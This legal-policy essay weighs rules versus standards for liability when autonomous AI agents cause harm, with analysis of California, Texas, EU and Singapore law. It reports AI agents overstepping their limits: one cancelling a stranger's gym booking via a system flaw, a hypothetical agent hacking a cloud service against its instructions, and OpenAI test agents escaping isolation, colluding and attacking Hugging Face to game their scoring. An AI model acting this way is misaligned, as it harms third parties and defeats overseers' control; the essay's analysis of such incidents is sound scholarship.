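# Rules or Standards: Liability for Harm Done by Autonomous AI Agents

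## When an AI agent does harm, what are the two ways of deciding who pays?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as using websites, accounts or payments, with little step-by-step human direction. When an agent harms somebody, there are two ways to decide who bears the loss. Lawmakers can write a rule, also called a bright-line rule, which sets conditions beforehand so that a court only has to check whether the defendant met them. Or they can write a standard, which uses open words like "reasonable care" and lets a court decide after the harm what those words required. Lawmakers face this choice in most areas of law, from speed limits to pollution control. Agents make it harder because their abilities change within months, so a condition that fits them this year may not fit them next year.

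### A place in a full fitness class

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported what may be the country's first known cyber attack by an AI agent that nobody had told to attack anything. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives the fullest retelling. A man named Andrew, tired of booking gym classes by hand, set up OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that works with different language models, and ran it on Anthropic's Claude model. The agent found that the gym's booking system accepted reservations months further ahead than the gym allowed, and never checked whether the person cancelling a place held it. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for a popular class. The agent cancelled the first person's place, which moved Andrew up to third.

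He told the agent to undo this, but it couldn't. The booking system did check identity when somebody joined a waitlist, so the stranger would have to rejoin in person, at the back.

Accounts differ on whether the agent acted before Andrew asked it to move him up the waitlist, which would matter in court. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent found and used the flaw only after he asked. The Next Web, following the ABC, reports that the agent made the first cancellation before he asked, while it was testing what it could do. The security researcher Florian Roth blames Andrew more than the software, because he asked to jump the queue when the gym offered no legitimate way to do so.

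Three parties are usually involved with an agent: the developer, who builds the model (here, Anthropic); the deployer, who puts an agent built on that model to work; and the user, who gives it a task. Andrew was both deployer and user because he ran the software himself. If he had subscribed to a ready-made assistant, the company selling it would have been the deployer. Supply chains are often longer. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a group of lawyers convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, adds the suppliers of tools, platforms and finished agent systems. In the gym case, a lawyer would also look at the people who wrote OpenClaw and the firm whose booking software had the flaw.

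Nobody can sue the agent. "Only a legal person can be liable at law," the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told the ABC, and a legal person is a human being, a company or some other body that the law recognises. An agent also owns nothing it could pay with, so a claim has to be made against a person or company, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains. Many scholars doubt that such claims should succeed, because they think AI models are too opaque and unpredictable for ordinary ideas of causation. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, calls this position technological exceptionalism. California's legislature has rejected it on one point. Under a state law in force since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system is barred from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026).

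*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a scheme by three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, that draws on medieval English law on animals. The law controlled dangerous dogs through their owners, while wolves had no owners and people killed them. The researchers would sort AI systems in a similar way, by how much risk a system poses and whether anyone can be held responsible for it. Andrew's agent had an owner, and the harm was small. The difficulty for a court in his case would be choosing which test to hold him to.

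### A rule and a standard for the same case

Suppose a legislature were choosing between two tests for cases like this one: a rule that forbids any irreversible action without a logged human confirmation, and a standard that requires reasonable care in deployment. The rule is hypothetical, but it is close to advice that people already give. The technology journalist Graham Barlow now ends every agent prompt with an instruction to take no irreversible action without asking first. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber-security agency, responded to the gym report by recommending that a human review, approve and monitor what agents do.

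Under the rule, a court needs to know only whether the removal was irreversible and whether a log shows that a human confirmed it. The agent told Andrew that it could not add the person back, and by ASD's account the user never explicitly approved the removal. Andrew therefore broke the rule whichever version of the order of events is right, and a clerk could have established this quickly.

Under the standard, the order of events matters. If Andrew asked to jump the queue after the agent had already booked past the gym's limit, a judge might think that a careful person would have stopped there. If the cancellation came first, the judge would have to ask whether it was careless to let an agent use a shared booking system at all. The judge would also consider what precautions people normally took in August 2026 and what warnings came with OpenClaw and Claude, and two judges could disagree in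 good faith about the result.

Lawmakers give a rule its content *ex ante*, before people act, while courts give a standard its content *ex post*, after people have acted. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, bases an economic analysis on this distinction, including when each is cheaper. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, illustrates the difference with water pollution. A rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids releasing "hazardous" substances and leaves a court to decide after a release whether the substance was hazardous.

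Rules and standards differ by degree, and most laws fall somewhere between the two. Even the rule about irreversible actions needs some interpretation. The agent could not restore the stranger's place, but the company that runs the booking system probably could have, so a court would have to decide whether "irreversible" means irreversible by the agent or by anybody. A standard can also become more like a rule. Kaplow imagines a ban on "hazardous" releases where everyone knows that judges will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous. The ban then works almost as if it listed the study's results. If Australian courts came to treat the advice on human approval as the measure of reasonable care, and deployers knew it, the standard for agents would work much like the rule.

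Kaplow argues that rules can be more detailed than standards. Tax codes are rules, and they draw far more distinctions than a jury would if asked what a person ought to pay. In a negligence case over a modest sum, the parties do not commission expert studies and the judge does not weigh every conceivable factor, so a dispute over a place on a gym waitlist would get very little of a court's attention. A rule for agents could run to fifty pages, with separate conditions for payments, medical records and restaurant bookings. Rules and standards differ in whether the detail is settled before or after the harm, which is a separate question from how much detail the law contains.

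### Fault, and who enforces

People confuse two other choices with the choice between rules and standards. The first is whether liability depends on how careful the defendant was. Under negligence, defendants pay for harm that resulted from their failure to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay for harm they caused even if they were careful.

A hypothetical case from IMDA, published three months before the Australian story and similar to it, shows the difference. Alice tells her agent to sign up for a popular class that opens at midnight, and to ask her before any high-impact step. The cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance. The agent reasons that Alice is asleep and the class might fill up, so it hacks into the service. The break-in prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers become victims of identity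 theft. The Singapore group considered the model developer, the toolmaker, the company that sold the agent, and Alice, and accepted that the harm could have happened even if all of them had taken reasonable care. In that case, nobody would pay under negligence, and the victims of identity theft would bear the loss. Under strict liability somebody would pay, and the law would have to decide who. Some members objected that strict liability would treat a company that had invested in testing and safeguards the same as one that had not.

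The other choice is whether a public agency enforces the law by policing conduct and imposing fines, or victims enforce it by suing for damages. Fines usually go to the state, so an agency can punish a company severely while the injured person gets nothing. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes governments using both methods at once for AI.

Each of these choices is independent of the choice between rules and standards, as the examples below show.

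| | Content mostly fixed beforehand | Content mostly filled in afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Victim sues, strict liability | The law names one actor who must compensate the victim first and recover from the others later (an option in IMDA's paper) | The EU's new product-liability directive: the maker pays if the software was "defective" |
| Victim sues, negligence | A self-driving car runs a red light, and the court infers fault from that alone | The victim must show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards |
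| Agency enforces | The US Take It Down Act: platforms must remove validly reported intimate images within 48 hours | The EU's AI Act: regulators can fine companies that fail to label AI-generated content appropriately |

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave Axios the red-light example to show that a court can find fault without examining the software. The example works because traffic law already says what a careful driver does at a red light. No equally settled signal exists yet for agents on the internet. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. That would leave victims with ordinary negligence, where norms of reasonable practice are still forming.

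Strict liability can be a rule or a standard, though people often assume it is always a rule. "Whoever deploys an agent pays for the harm it does" is a very simple rule, and a court applying it has no conduct to judge. Product liability is also strict, in that the victim need not prove carelessness, but the victim does have to prove a defect. The EU directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, ties defect largely to the safety that people are entitled to expect. People are surely entitled to expect that an assistant that books gym classes will never touch a stranger's booking. It is less obvious that they are entitled to expect it never to exploit a flaw nobody knew about. A judge would have to decide that after the event, much as a judge decides what reasonable care was. So a legislature that adopts strict liability to escape the vagueness of negligence may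 face similar vagueness over what counts as a defect.

### When the defendant has no money

A victim can win under any of these tests and still collect nothing. Most businesses operate through companies with limited liability, so if the company cannot pay its debts, the owners lose no more than they invested. Suppose a start-up runs booking agents through a company with $20,000 in the bank, and one of them causes a data leak like the one in the Singapore hypothetical, costing the victims $2 million. The victims can recover at most 1% of their losses, and less if the company has other creditors. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it has too few assets to pay the damages. An individual with no savings is judgment-proof too, but a company can be set up that way on purpose. Limited liability also weakens the incentive to prevent harm, since owners who can lose only $20,000 have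 little reason to spend $100,000 on safeguards. Courts sometimes set limited liability aside and make the owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the veil. Lawmakers can also assign liability to a party that has money, and the Singapore group mentioned financial capability as one ground for deciding who should pay first.

### Four tests

A way of deciding who pays can fail in four respects, and each gives a test for comparing rules with standards.

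The first criterion is accuracy, meaning whether liability falls only on people who could have prevented the harm with reasonable precautions. Under the confirmation rule, Andrew would be liable. So would a deployer whose agent gave up its own user's place on a full waitlist without a logged confirmation, even if no one else was hurt. But the rule would not cover the agent's earlier trick of booking months past the gym's limit, since anyone can cancel a booking.

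Gaming a test means meeting its wording while leaving the danger in place. For example, a deployer could ask each user to click "approve all future actions" at sign-up. Every later action would then have a logged human confirmation, even though no human had looked at it.

Uncertainty mainly hurts people who have to act before a court has told them what the test requires. Nobody could have told Andrew in advance what reasonable care meant for a man with a home-made booking agent. Some people in that position spend too much on precautions or give up a useful activity, and others accept the risk.

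The last test is whether victims are paid. They won't be if the liable company has no money, or if they don't know that an agent harmed them and so never bring a claim under either a rule or a standard. The person whose place on a list the agent cancelled appears in its messages only as a user ID, and according to The Next Web nobody seems to have contacted them.

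## What do today's laws and lawsuits use: rules or standards?

If the person who lost the gym place sued in San Francisco, Berlin or Singapore today, a judge would decide most of the case under a standard. Lawmakers have begun to add rules for AI, but few of those rules settle who pays. Most govern what a defendant may plead or what a judge must presume until someone proves otherwise.

### How a safety rule gets into a negligence case

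American negligence law starts from a broad standard. The California Legislature, in its analysis of a 2025 AI bill, summarised the state's version as making people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". Judges and juries decide what that requires in each case.

A safety statute can replace the question of whether someone acted reasonably with the narrower question of whether they broke the statute. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man died when a car hit his buggy at night. A New York statute required lights, and the buggy had none. The state's highest court held that driving without lights and without an excuse was negligence in itself, so a jury could not treat it as reasonable. Lawyers call this doctrine negligence per se.

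Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US injury law that courts often follow, breaking a statute automatically counts as carelessness only if the statute aims to prevent the kind of accident that happened and the victim belongs to the group it protects. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a storm washed sheep off a ship that lacked the pens an official order required. The owner of the sheep lost the case because the order existed to stop disease spreading between animals. In California, a breach creates only a rebuttable presumption of carelessness, which defendants can overcome by showing that they did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done.

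If California enacted the confirmation rule from the gym example, the person who lost the place would show that the agent cancelled it, that no log records a confirmation, and that lawmakers wrote the rule to protect people in that position. Andrew would then have to justify himself, and nobody would need to ask what a careful hobbyist did in August 2026.

Obeying a statute helps a defendant much less than breaking one hurts. Under the Restatement, compliance is evidence of care, but a jury can still find the defendant careless, because legislatures usually set a minimum. A jury could find a deployer negligent for collecting blanket approvals at sign-up, even if that satisfied the confirmation rule. Gaming a safety rule therefore helps a defendant little in an ordinary negligence suit, but it helps far more where the legislature has made compliance a defence, as some have. Texas, for example,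 presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met mandatory federal safety standards, although the victim can rebut the presumption.

At present there are few safety statutes for an agent to break. Laws against computer intrusion might apply, but they depend on a person's state of mind. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes whoever "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. The law recognises no intention in an agent, and Andrew may not have intended any unauthorised access. IMDA's paper concludes that courts can "look through" an agent to the person who instructed it when it did as it was told. It finds human intention hard to attribute when the agent departed from its instructions, so the existing rules fit worst in the cases where people most want a clear answer.

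### Defective products

American victims can also bring product-liability claims. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes a ten-count suit that pleads strict liability alongside negligence, gross negligence and public nuisance. The suit concerns conversations with ChatGPT, including those of a 16-year-old who died by suicide, but a victim could bring the same claims against the maker of an agent.

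The tests for a defective design are standards. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk. This is close to a test of whether the maker was careful. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), victims can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

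The law is also unsettled on whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot to proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not the ideas it expressed. Wrongly canceling a booking is more like a machine fault than speech, so the argument for treating an agent as a product looks stronger than for a chatbot.

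### California removes one excuse

The bill the legislature was analysing, AB 316, became California's ban on defendants blaming an AI's autonomy, the clearest bright-line rule so far on AI harm. LegiScan's *CA AB316* records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0 and enactment on 13 October 2025. If Californian law governed the gym case, the ban, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, would bind Anthropic, the people who wrote OpenClaw and Andrew.

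California bars defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because an AI agent caused the harm. Late amendments in the Senate clarified that defendants may still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A defendant may argue, for example, that nobody could have foreseen that a booking assistant would cancel a stranger's place. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted", and a competent lawyer will often be able to rephrase a barred argument as a permitted one.

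AB 316's ban probably matters most for a doctrine called superseding cause. If a third person commits an unforeseeable crime between the defendant's carelessness and the harm, courts sometimes treat the crime as a new cause that ends the defendant's responsibility. A developer might have asked courts to treat an agent's decision the same way. AB 316 makes that hard, although judges will have to decide when permitted evidence about causation amounts to the forbidden defense. The law imposes no duty and does not presume fault, so the victim still has to prove that somebody failed to take ordinary care.

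### Texas protects those who follow a framework

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with certain aims, such as encouraging self-harm or crime, or discriminating unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with a recognised risk-management framework. The act names one such framework, the generative-AI profile published by NIST, the federal standards agency.

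The Texas act's reference to NIST looks like a rule but works partly like a standard. The profile is a voluntary list of around 200 suggested actions, many of them general, and the word "substantially" leaves a judge to decide how many a company can skip. The act refers to the most recent version of the profile, which is useful because the content can change without a vote by the Texas legislature.

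The protection has limited effect in accidents with agents. The violations require intent, so a developer will seldom be in breach because its agent did something nobody wanted. The act also gives victims no right to sue under it and does not affect their ordinary negligence claims.

A separate Texas law on data breaches, in force since September 2025, applies more directly to civil suits. It protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from exemplary damages, which courts add as punishment, if they had a cybersecurity programme that met the law's conditions. The conditions are stricter for larger businesses. A firm with fewer than 20 employees needs simple measures such as password policies and staff training, while the largest firms covered need to follow a full recognised framework. A small deployer whose agent leaks customer records would know beforehand how to avoid exemplary damages,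 and its customers could still recover their losses.

### A federal draft that would name the developer

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would go further and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, and it would not override stronger state laws.

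Naming the developer in advance would remove much of the dispute about which company in the chain should pay. If the final text requires no proof of carelessness, courts would have two main questions left, causation and the meaning of "unintended". The second could be hard to settle. Andrew wanted to move up the waitlist but did not ask the agent to cancel anybody's place. A court could call the cancellation unintended because nobody chose that method, or intended because it achieved what he wanted. If the court called it unintended, Anthropic would pay for harm done by an agent that somebody else had set up and connected to a booking system.

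### The EU's new product law

European Union member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. Its test of defect is open-ended, but Article 7 lists factors for courts to consider, including the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale. A product is not defective merely because a better one came out later, which matters for software that its maker replaces every few months.

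The directive's rules concern proof. Victims normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Under Article 10, however, the court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to hand over evidence that the court ordered it to disclose, if the product obviously malfunctioned during ordinary use, or if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage that the victim suffered.

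The presumption from a breached requirement resembles negligence per se and has the same condition about purpose that defeated the owner of the sheep. The maker can rebut it. It also has limited use so far because, as Axios notes, the AI Act's more consequential duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. Even when they do, a gym-booking assistant would probably not count as high-risk. Victims of agents will have to rely more on the presumption about obvious malfunctions. An assistant that hacks a cloud service to book a class, as Alice's did in the Singapore hypothetical, seems a fair example of such a malfunction.

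Another provision requires the court to presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. This is also a standard, because the judge decides what is excessively difficult and what is likely.

Under the directive, only human beings can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work. The person who lost the gym place would get nothing. People who lost money to identity theft after Alice's agent leaked their documents would probably get nothing either, because the directive excludes purely financial loss. These exclusions are clear, and they cover much of the harm that a software agent is likely to do.

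Makers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed it. How this applies to agents is uncertain. A maker might argue that no test would have revealed the behaviour that caused the harm. A victim might answer that agents are known to behave unexpectedly, and that the defect was the lack of any barrier to contain such behaviour.

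In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October. Unlike negligence per se, the proposal would have used the breach of a safety rule to help prove causation. If a claimant proved that the defendant broke a duty meant to prevent the harm, that the breach had probably influenced what the AI did, and that the AI's output caused the damage, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. Victims of AI find that step the hardest to prove. Without this law, claims against a careless deployer, or for losses outside the product directive, depend on national law. In Germany, for instance, anyone who culpably breaks a statute meant to protect others must compensate them.

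### Why Singapore is waiting

The Singapore group made no specific policy recommendations, and most of its members thought the existing common law could handle many cases. Singapore's product-liability law applies only in narrow situations and does not cover losses from AI. The group advised against extending it without further study.

It has other doubts about strict liability besides the complaint that careful firms would pay as much as careless ones. Courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for dangerous activities whose effects have a limited reach. The classic English case, *Rylands v Fletcher*, concerned a reservoir that burst and flooded a neighbouring mine. Some members thought that an agent acting unexpectedly resembled the escaping water, while others were wary of calling agents dangerous things. An agent's harm can also spread unpredictably, and a firm facing open-ended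 liability might stay out of the market. Users who knew that somebody else would always pay might become careless. Some members replied that firms know the agents they release are unpredictable, so good precautions should not excuse the firms.

Members of the group were uneasy with unlimited strict liability. As a compromise, they discussed restricting it to high-risk uses or to consumer cases, capping the amount owed, or limiting it by the number of steps between the agent and the victim. These limits are all bright-line rules too.

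They also had trouble with the negligence standard, because they could not say what safeguards are reasonable for a system meant to make its own decisions. For consumers, they suggested asking what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do, and doubted that such a person must watch an agent constantly. Singapore law also requires a close enough relationship between the parties before one owes the other a duty of care. A company that sells booking agents may have no such relationship with strangers whose files its agent exposes.

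In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's best-known case on automated decisions, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led trading software to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The majority upheld the trades after asking what the programmer knew when writing the software. The dissenting judge asked what a reasonable trader would have thought of the result. The majority's test depends on facts that exist before the trade, and IMDA points out that the dissent's test would reduce commercial certainty. But the majority's test is hard to apply to an agent that makes choices its programmer never considered.

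| Instrument | Fixed beforehand | Left to the court | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence law | Little, unless a safety statute applies | What reasonable care required | In force |
| California's AB 316 | Nobody may plead that the AI acted autonomously | Care, causation, foreseeability, shares of fault | In force since January 2026 |
| Texas AI act | Forbidden aims, penalties, a named framework | Intent, and whether compliance was "substantial" | In force since January 2026 |
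| SAFE AI Act | The developer is the one who pays | Causation, and what was "unintended" | Discussion draft |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Who can claim, which losses count, what triggers a presumption | Whether the product was defective | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | What triggers a presumption of causation | Fault, and whether it probably influenced the AI | Withdrawn in 2025 |
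| Singapore negligence law | Little | Duty, care, foreseeability | In force; no AI-specific change |

### California v. OpenAI

The largest test of these standards so far is a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reconstructs what happened. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. On 8 July it began launching tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. Some had tasks that were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

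The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. They recognised that the attack was outside their tasks but joined in anyway. KQED reports that the models were told to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. Hugging Face found that the attackers had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

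The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned fixes. Their report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did, but it provides little evidence of whether OpenAI had been careful.

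On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares. Both are broad standards, far older than AI agents. Bonta did not plead negligence. California also has a newer law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents. But a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face.

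The state wants orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Neither claim would pay Hugging Face damages. The amount per violation is fixed, but a court has to decide how to count violations. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. At one violation each, 80 incidents would cost each defendant $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Courts can also count deceptive statements as violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson based on a count of its misleading marketing communications.

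Bonta mainly alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI knew its models could act destructively, deliberately removed protections from them during experiments, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

It may not be enough for OpenAI to answer that nobody expected hundreds of isolated agents to find one another and organise. In analysing foreseeability, the Singapore group separated the risk of harm, the type of harm and the manner in which it happened, and noted that courts generally do not require a defendant to have foreseen the manner. California courts likewise tend to ask about the general kind of harm. A company that trains agents to break into computers, and tests them in an environment with some connection to the outside, can foresee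 that one might break into the wrong computer. The number of agents and the way they cooperated would then matter little. Foreseeability is less central to these claims than to negligence, but knowledge still matters in nuisance. When a California appeal court held three companies responsible for lead paint in 2017, it relied on the fact that they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing the danger.

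AB 316 might stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it doesn't clearly apply. The law covers cases where AI allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the people of California, not Hugging Face.

A judge would find it harder to say which safeguards were good enough. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That argument may hurt OpenAI, because a problem every lab has identified is foreseeable. Common practice also doesn't settle what is reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, even though few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a necessary precaution.

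Since July OpenAI has built more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and added monitoring. The state would like to use these changes to show what was missing, but California's rules of evidence generally bar the use of later repairs to prove earlier fault. Lawmakers want defendants to make repairs without fear of creating evidence against themselves.

The deception claim avoids most of this difficulty. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI publicly promised strict controls and constant oversight, then broke its internal policies. OpenAI also disclosed only 27 of its incidents, according to Xinhua. A court can compare what the company told the public with what it did, without deciding how much isolation or monitoring a careful lab needs. OpenAI's own promises would serve as the rule. California could win on that ground alone, but other developers would then learn only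 that they must describe their safeguards truthfully, not which safeguards they need.

Four advocacy organisations sought a much broader ruling when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court that month, under the same Unfair Competition Law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that no reliable method exists for controlling frontier models. Bonta's case, by contrast, assumes that adequate safeguards were available and that OpenAI failed to use them. If the advocacy organisations are right, no company could have met the standard, and the judge would have to decide whether building the models at all is an unfair business practice.

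## When is it cheaper to settle the law in advance?

The judge in California's case against OpenAI may have to find out how thoroughly a careful laboratory isolates the agents it tests. Each side will pay experts to argue about it, and the parties to the next such case may have to pay for much the same argument. A legislature could have paid for one inquiry before July 2026 and published the answer for every laboratory. That would have been cheaper only if enough laboratories had used the answer before it went out of date.

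### Paying once or paying every time

*An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) weighs the costs of making law more precise against the benefits. Somebody has to study the activity, and legislators have to agree on the wording. Precise rules will also catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct, more so as circumstances change. In return, people can find out more easily what the law requires, courts can decide disputes faster, and fewer disputes reach court because both sides can predict the result. On this account, lawmakers should add precision until the cost of adding more exceeds the savings.

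Kaplow's 1992 article sets out the costs in chronological order, as the earlier example of hazardous substances illustrates. Lawmakers can write a standard such as "do not release hazardous substances" in a minute, while a rule listing those substances takes chemists months. With the list, a factory manager deciding whether to release a particular chemical can look it up. Without one, the manager pays a lawyer, and perhaps a chemist, to predict what a court would think. If a dispute follows, a court applying the rule only needs to know whether the factory released the chemical, while a court applying the standard also has to study the chemical. Society therefore pays for that study once under the rule, but under the standard it repeatedly pays for the study or for people's guesses about it.

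The answer therefore depends mostly on how often the question comes up. If a thousand factories use the chemical, one study costs little per factory. If a single factory will release it once in fifty years, lawmakers who study it in advance will probably waste their money. Managers are also more likely to obey the law if they can look it up for free than if they have to pay to find out what it requires.

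Settling the law in advance is cheaper only if the conduct is similar as well as frequent, and Kaplow uses negligence to explain why. Accidents are common, but they involve so many combinations of road, weather, vehicle and human error that any one combination is rare. A legislature that wrote a rule for every combination would spend most of its effort on accidents that never happen, whereas a court studies only those that do.

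Precedent narrows the gap between rules and standards. If a court decides that a chemical is hazardous, and other courts follow the decision, the next manager can look up the answer just as if a legislature had written it. The first lawsuit then covers the cost of working out the rule. This works only if the case goes to judgment, since a private settlement leaves no decision for others to consult.

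### A break-even sum

The comparison fits in one line. A rule is worth writing when:

extra drafting cost < (savings per year × years the rule lasts) − cost of the rule's errors

The drafting cost is "extra" because a standard also costs something to write. The savings per year are what people no longer spend on legal advice plus what the parties and the court no longer spend on each case.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a detailed rule on agents costs $10 million more to draft than a standard. The rule applies to 2,000 deployers, and each saves $4,000 a year in legal advice, for a total of $8 million. Twenty cases a year reach court, and each costs $150,000 less to decide, which saves another $3 million. Leaving errors aside, the rule saves $11 million a year and pays for itself in about 11 months. If it lasts only six months, it saves $5.5 million, and society loses $4.5 million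 by writing it.

The answer changes a great deal with the inputs:

| One change to the example | Net savings per year | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $11 million | 11 months |
| A tenth as many deployers and cases | $1.1 million | 9 years |
| Ten times as many deployers and cases | $110 million | about a month |
| The rule makes each deployer waste $2,500 a year on needless precautions | $6 million | 20 months |
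| The rule prevents two data leaks a year that cost $2 million each | $15 million | 8 months |

If the needless precautions cost each deployer $5,500 a year, they cancel the whole saving, and the rule never recovers its cost, however long it lasts. The last row shows that counting only legal bills can also understate the case for a rule, because preventing a few accidents can be worth more than all the lawyers' time.

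The figure for legal advice should also be treated with caution, because it assumes that deployers would buy advice if they had only a standard to go by. Kaplow expects only people with a moderate amount to gain to pay for advice. Those with little to gain give up the activity without finding out whether the law allows it, and those with a lot to gain go ahead without finding out. Andrew would not have paid a lawyer $4,000 before automating his gym bookings, so a rule would have saved him no fees, though it might have changed what he did if he had heard of it.

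Eleven months would be a very easy target in most areas of law, but whether it is easy for AI agents depends on how fast they change.

### Detail has its own price

Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), imagines an official deciding when airline pilots must stop flying. The official wants pilots to retire once the expected cost of their accidents exceeds the cost of replacing them, and drafts three versions of the law. The first grounds every pilot at 60, as American regulations then did. The second grounds any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third uses tables to list the combinations of age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements that disqualify a pilot.

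The tables support Kaplow's point that how detailed a law is and when its content is settled are separate choices. Like the age limit, the tables are fixed in advance, yet they may distinguish between pilots as finely as any judge could. A legislature that finds a rule for agents too crude can therefore write a more detailed one, and does not have to fall back on "reasonable care".

Finer rules cost more to draft, read and apply. They are worth the extra expense only where some conduct is much more harmful than other conduct and the people concerned learn which is which. Kaplow gives the example of complicated rules about the routes on which trucks may carry hazardous materials. Most drivers never carry any and will harmlessly ignore the rules, while the few who carry such loads regularly will study them. So a rule may still work well even if most people have never read it, and heavy spending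 on compliance may only mean that many people have good reason to check the rules.

This argument works less well for agents. A truck driver knows what is in the truck, but Andrew did not know that his agent would touch a stranger's booking, so he had no reason to look up a chapter on other people's accounts. When software chooses the conduct, the deployer cannot easily tell beforehand which pages are relevant. The agent could read the rule instead, since a language model can check fifty pages before each step for very little money. That would remove much of the burden of a long rule, provided the agent then obeyed it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went ahead even though they had recognised that the attack was outside their tasks.

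Detail can also make lawsuits harder to settle. If the outcome depends on a fact that only one side knows, the two sides will disagree about what the case is worth, an effect Kaplow takes from work by the economist Kathryn Spier. If a rule set lighter duties for agents that had passed a certain safety test, and only the developer had the results, victims could not tell whether a settlement offer was fair. More of them would go to trial, which would reduce the $150,000 saved per case.

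### Errors on both sides

The age limit of 60 for pilots shows that a rule can be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. It grounded healthy, experienced pilots of 61 but did nothing about a pilot of 58 with failing eyesight. Congress raised the limit to 65 in 2007, nearly fifty years after regulators adopted it.

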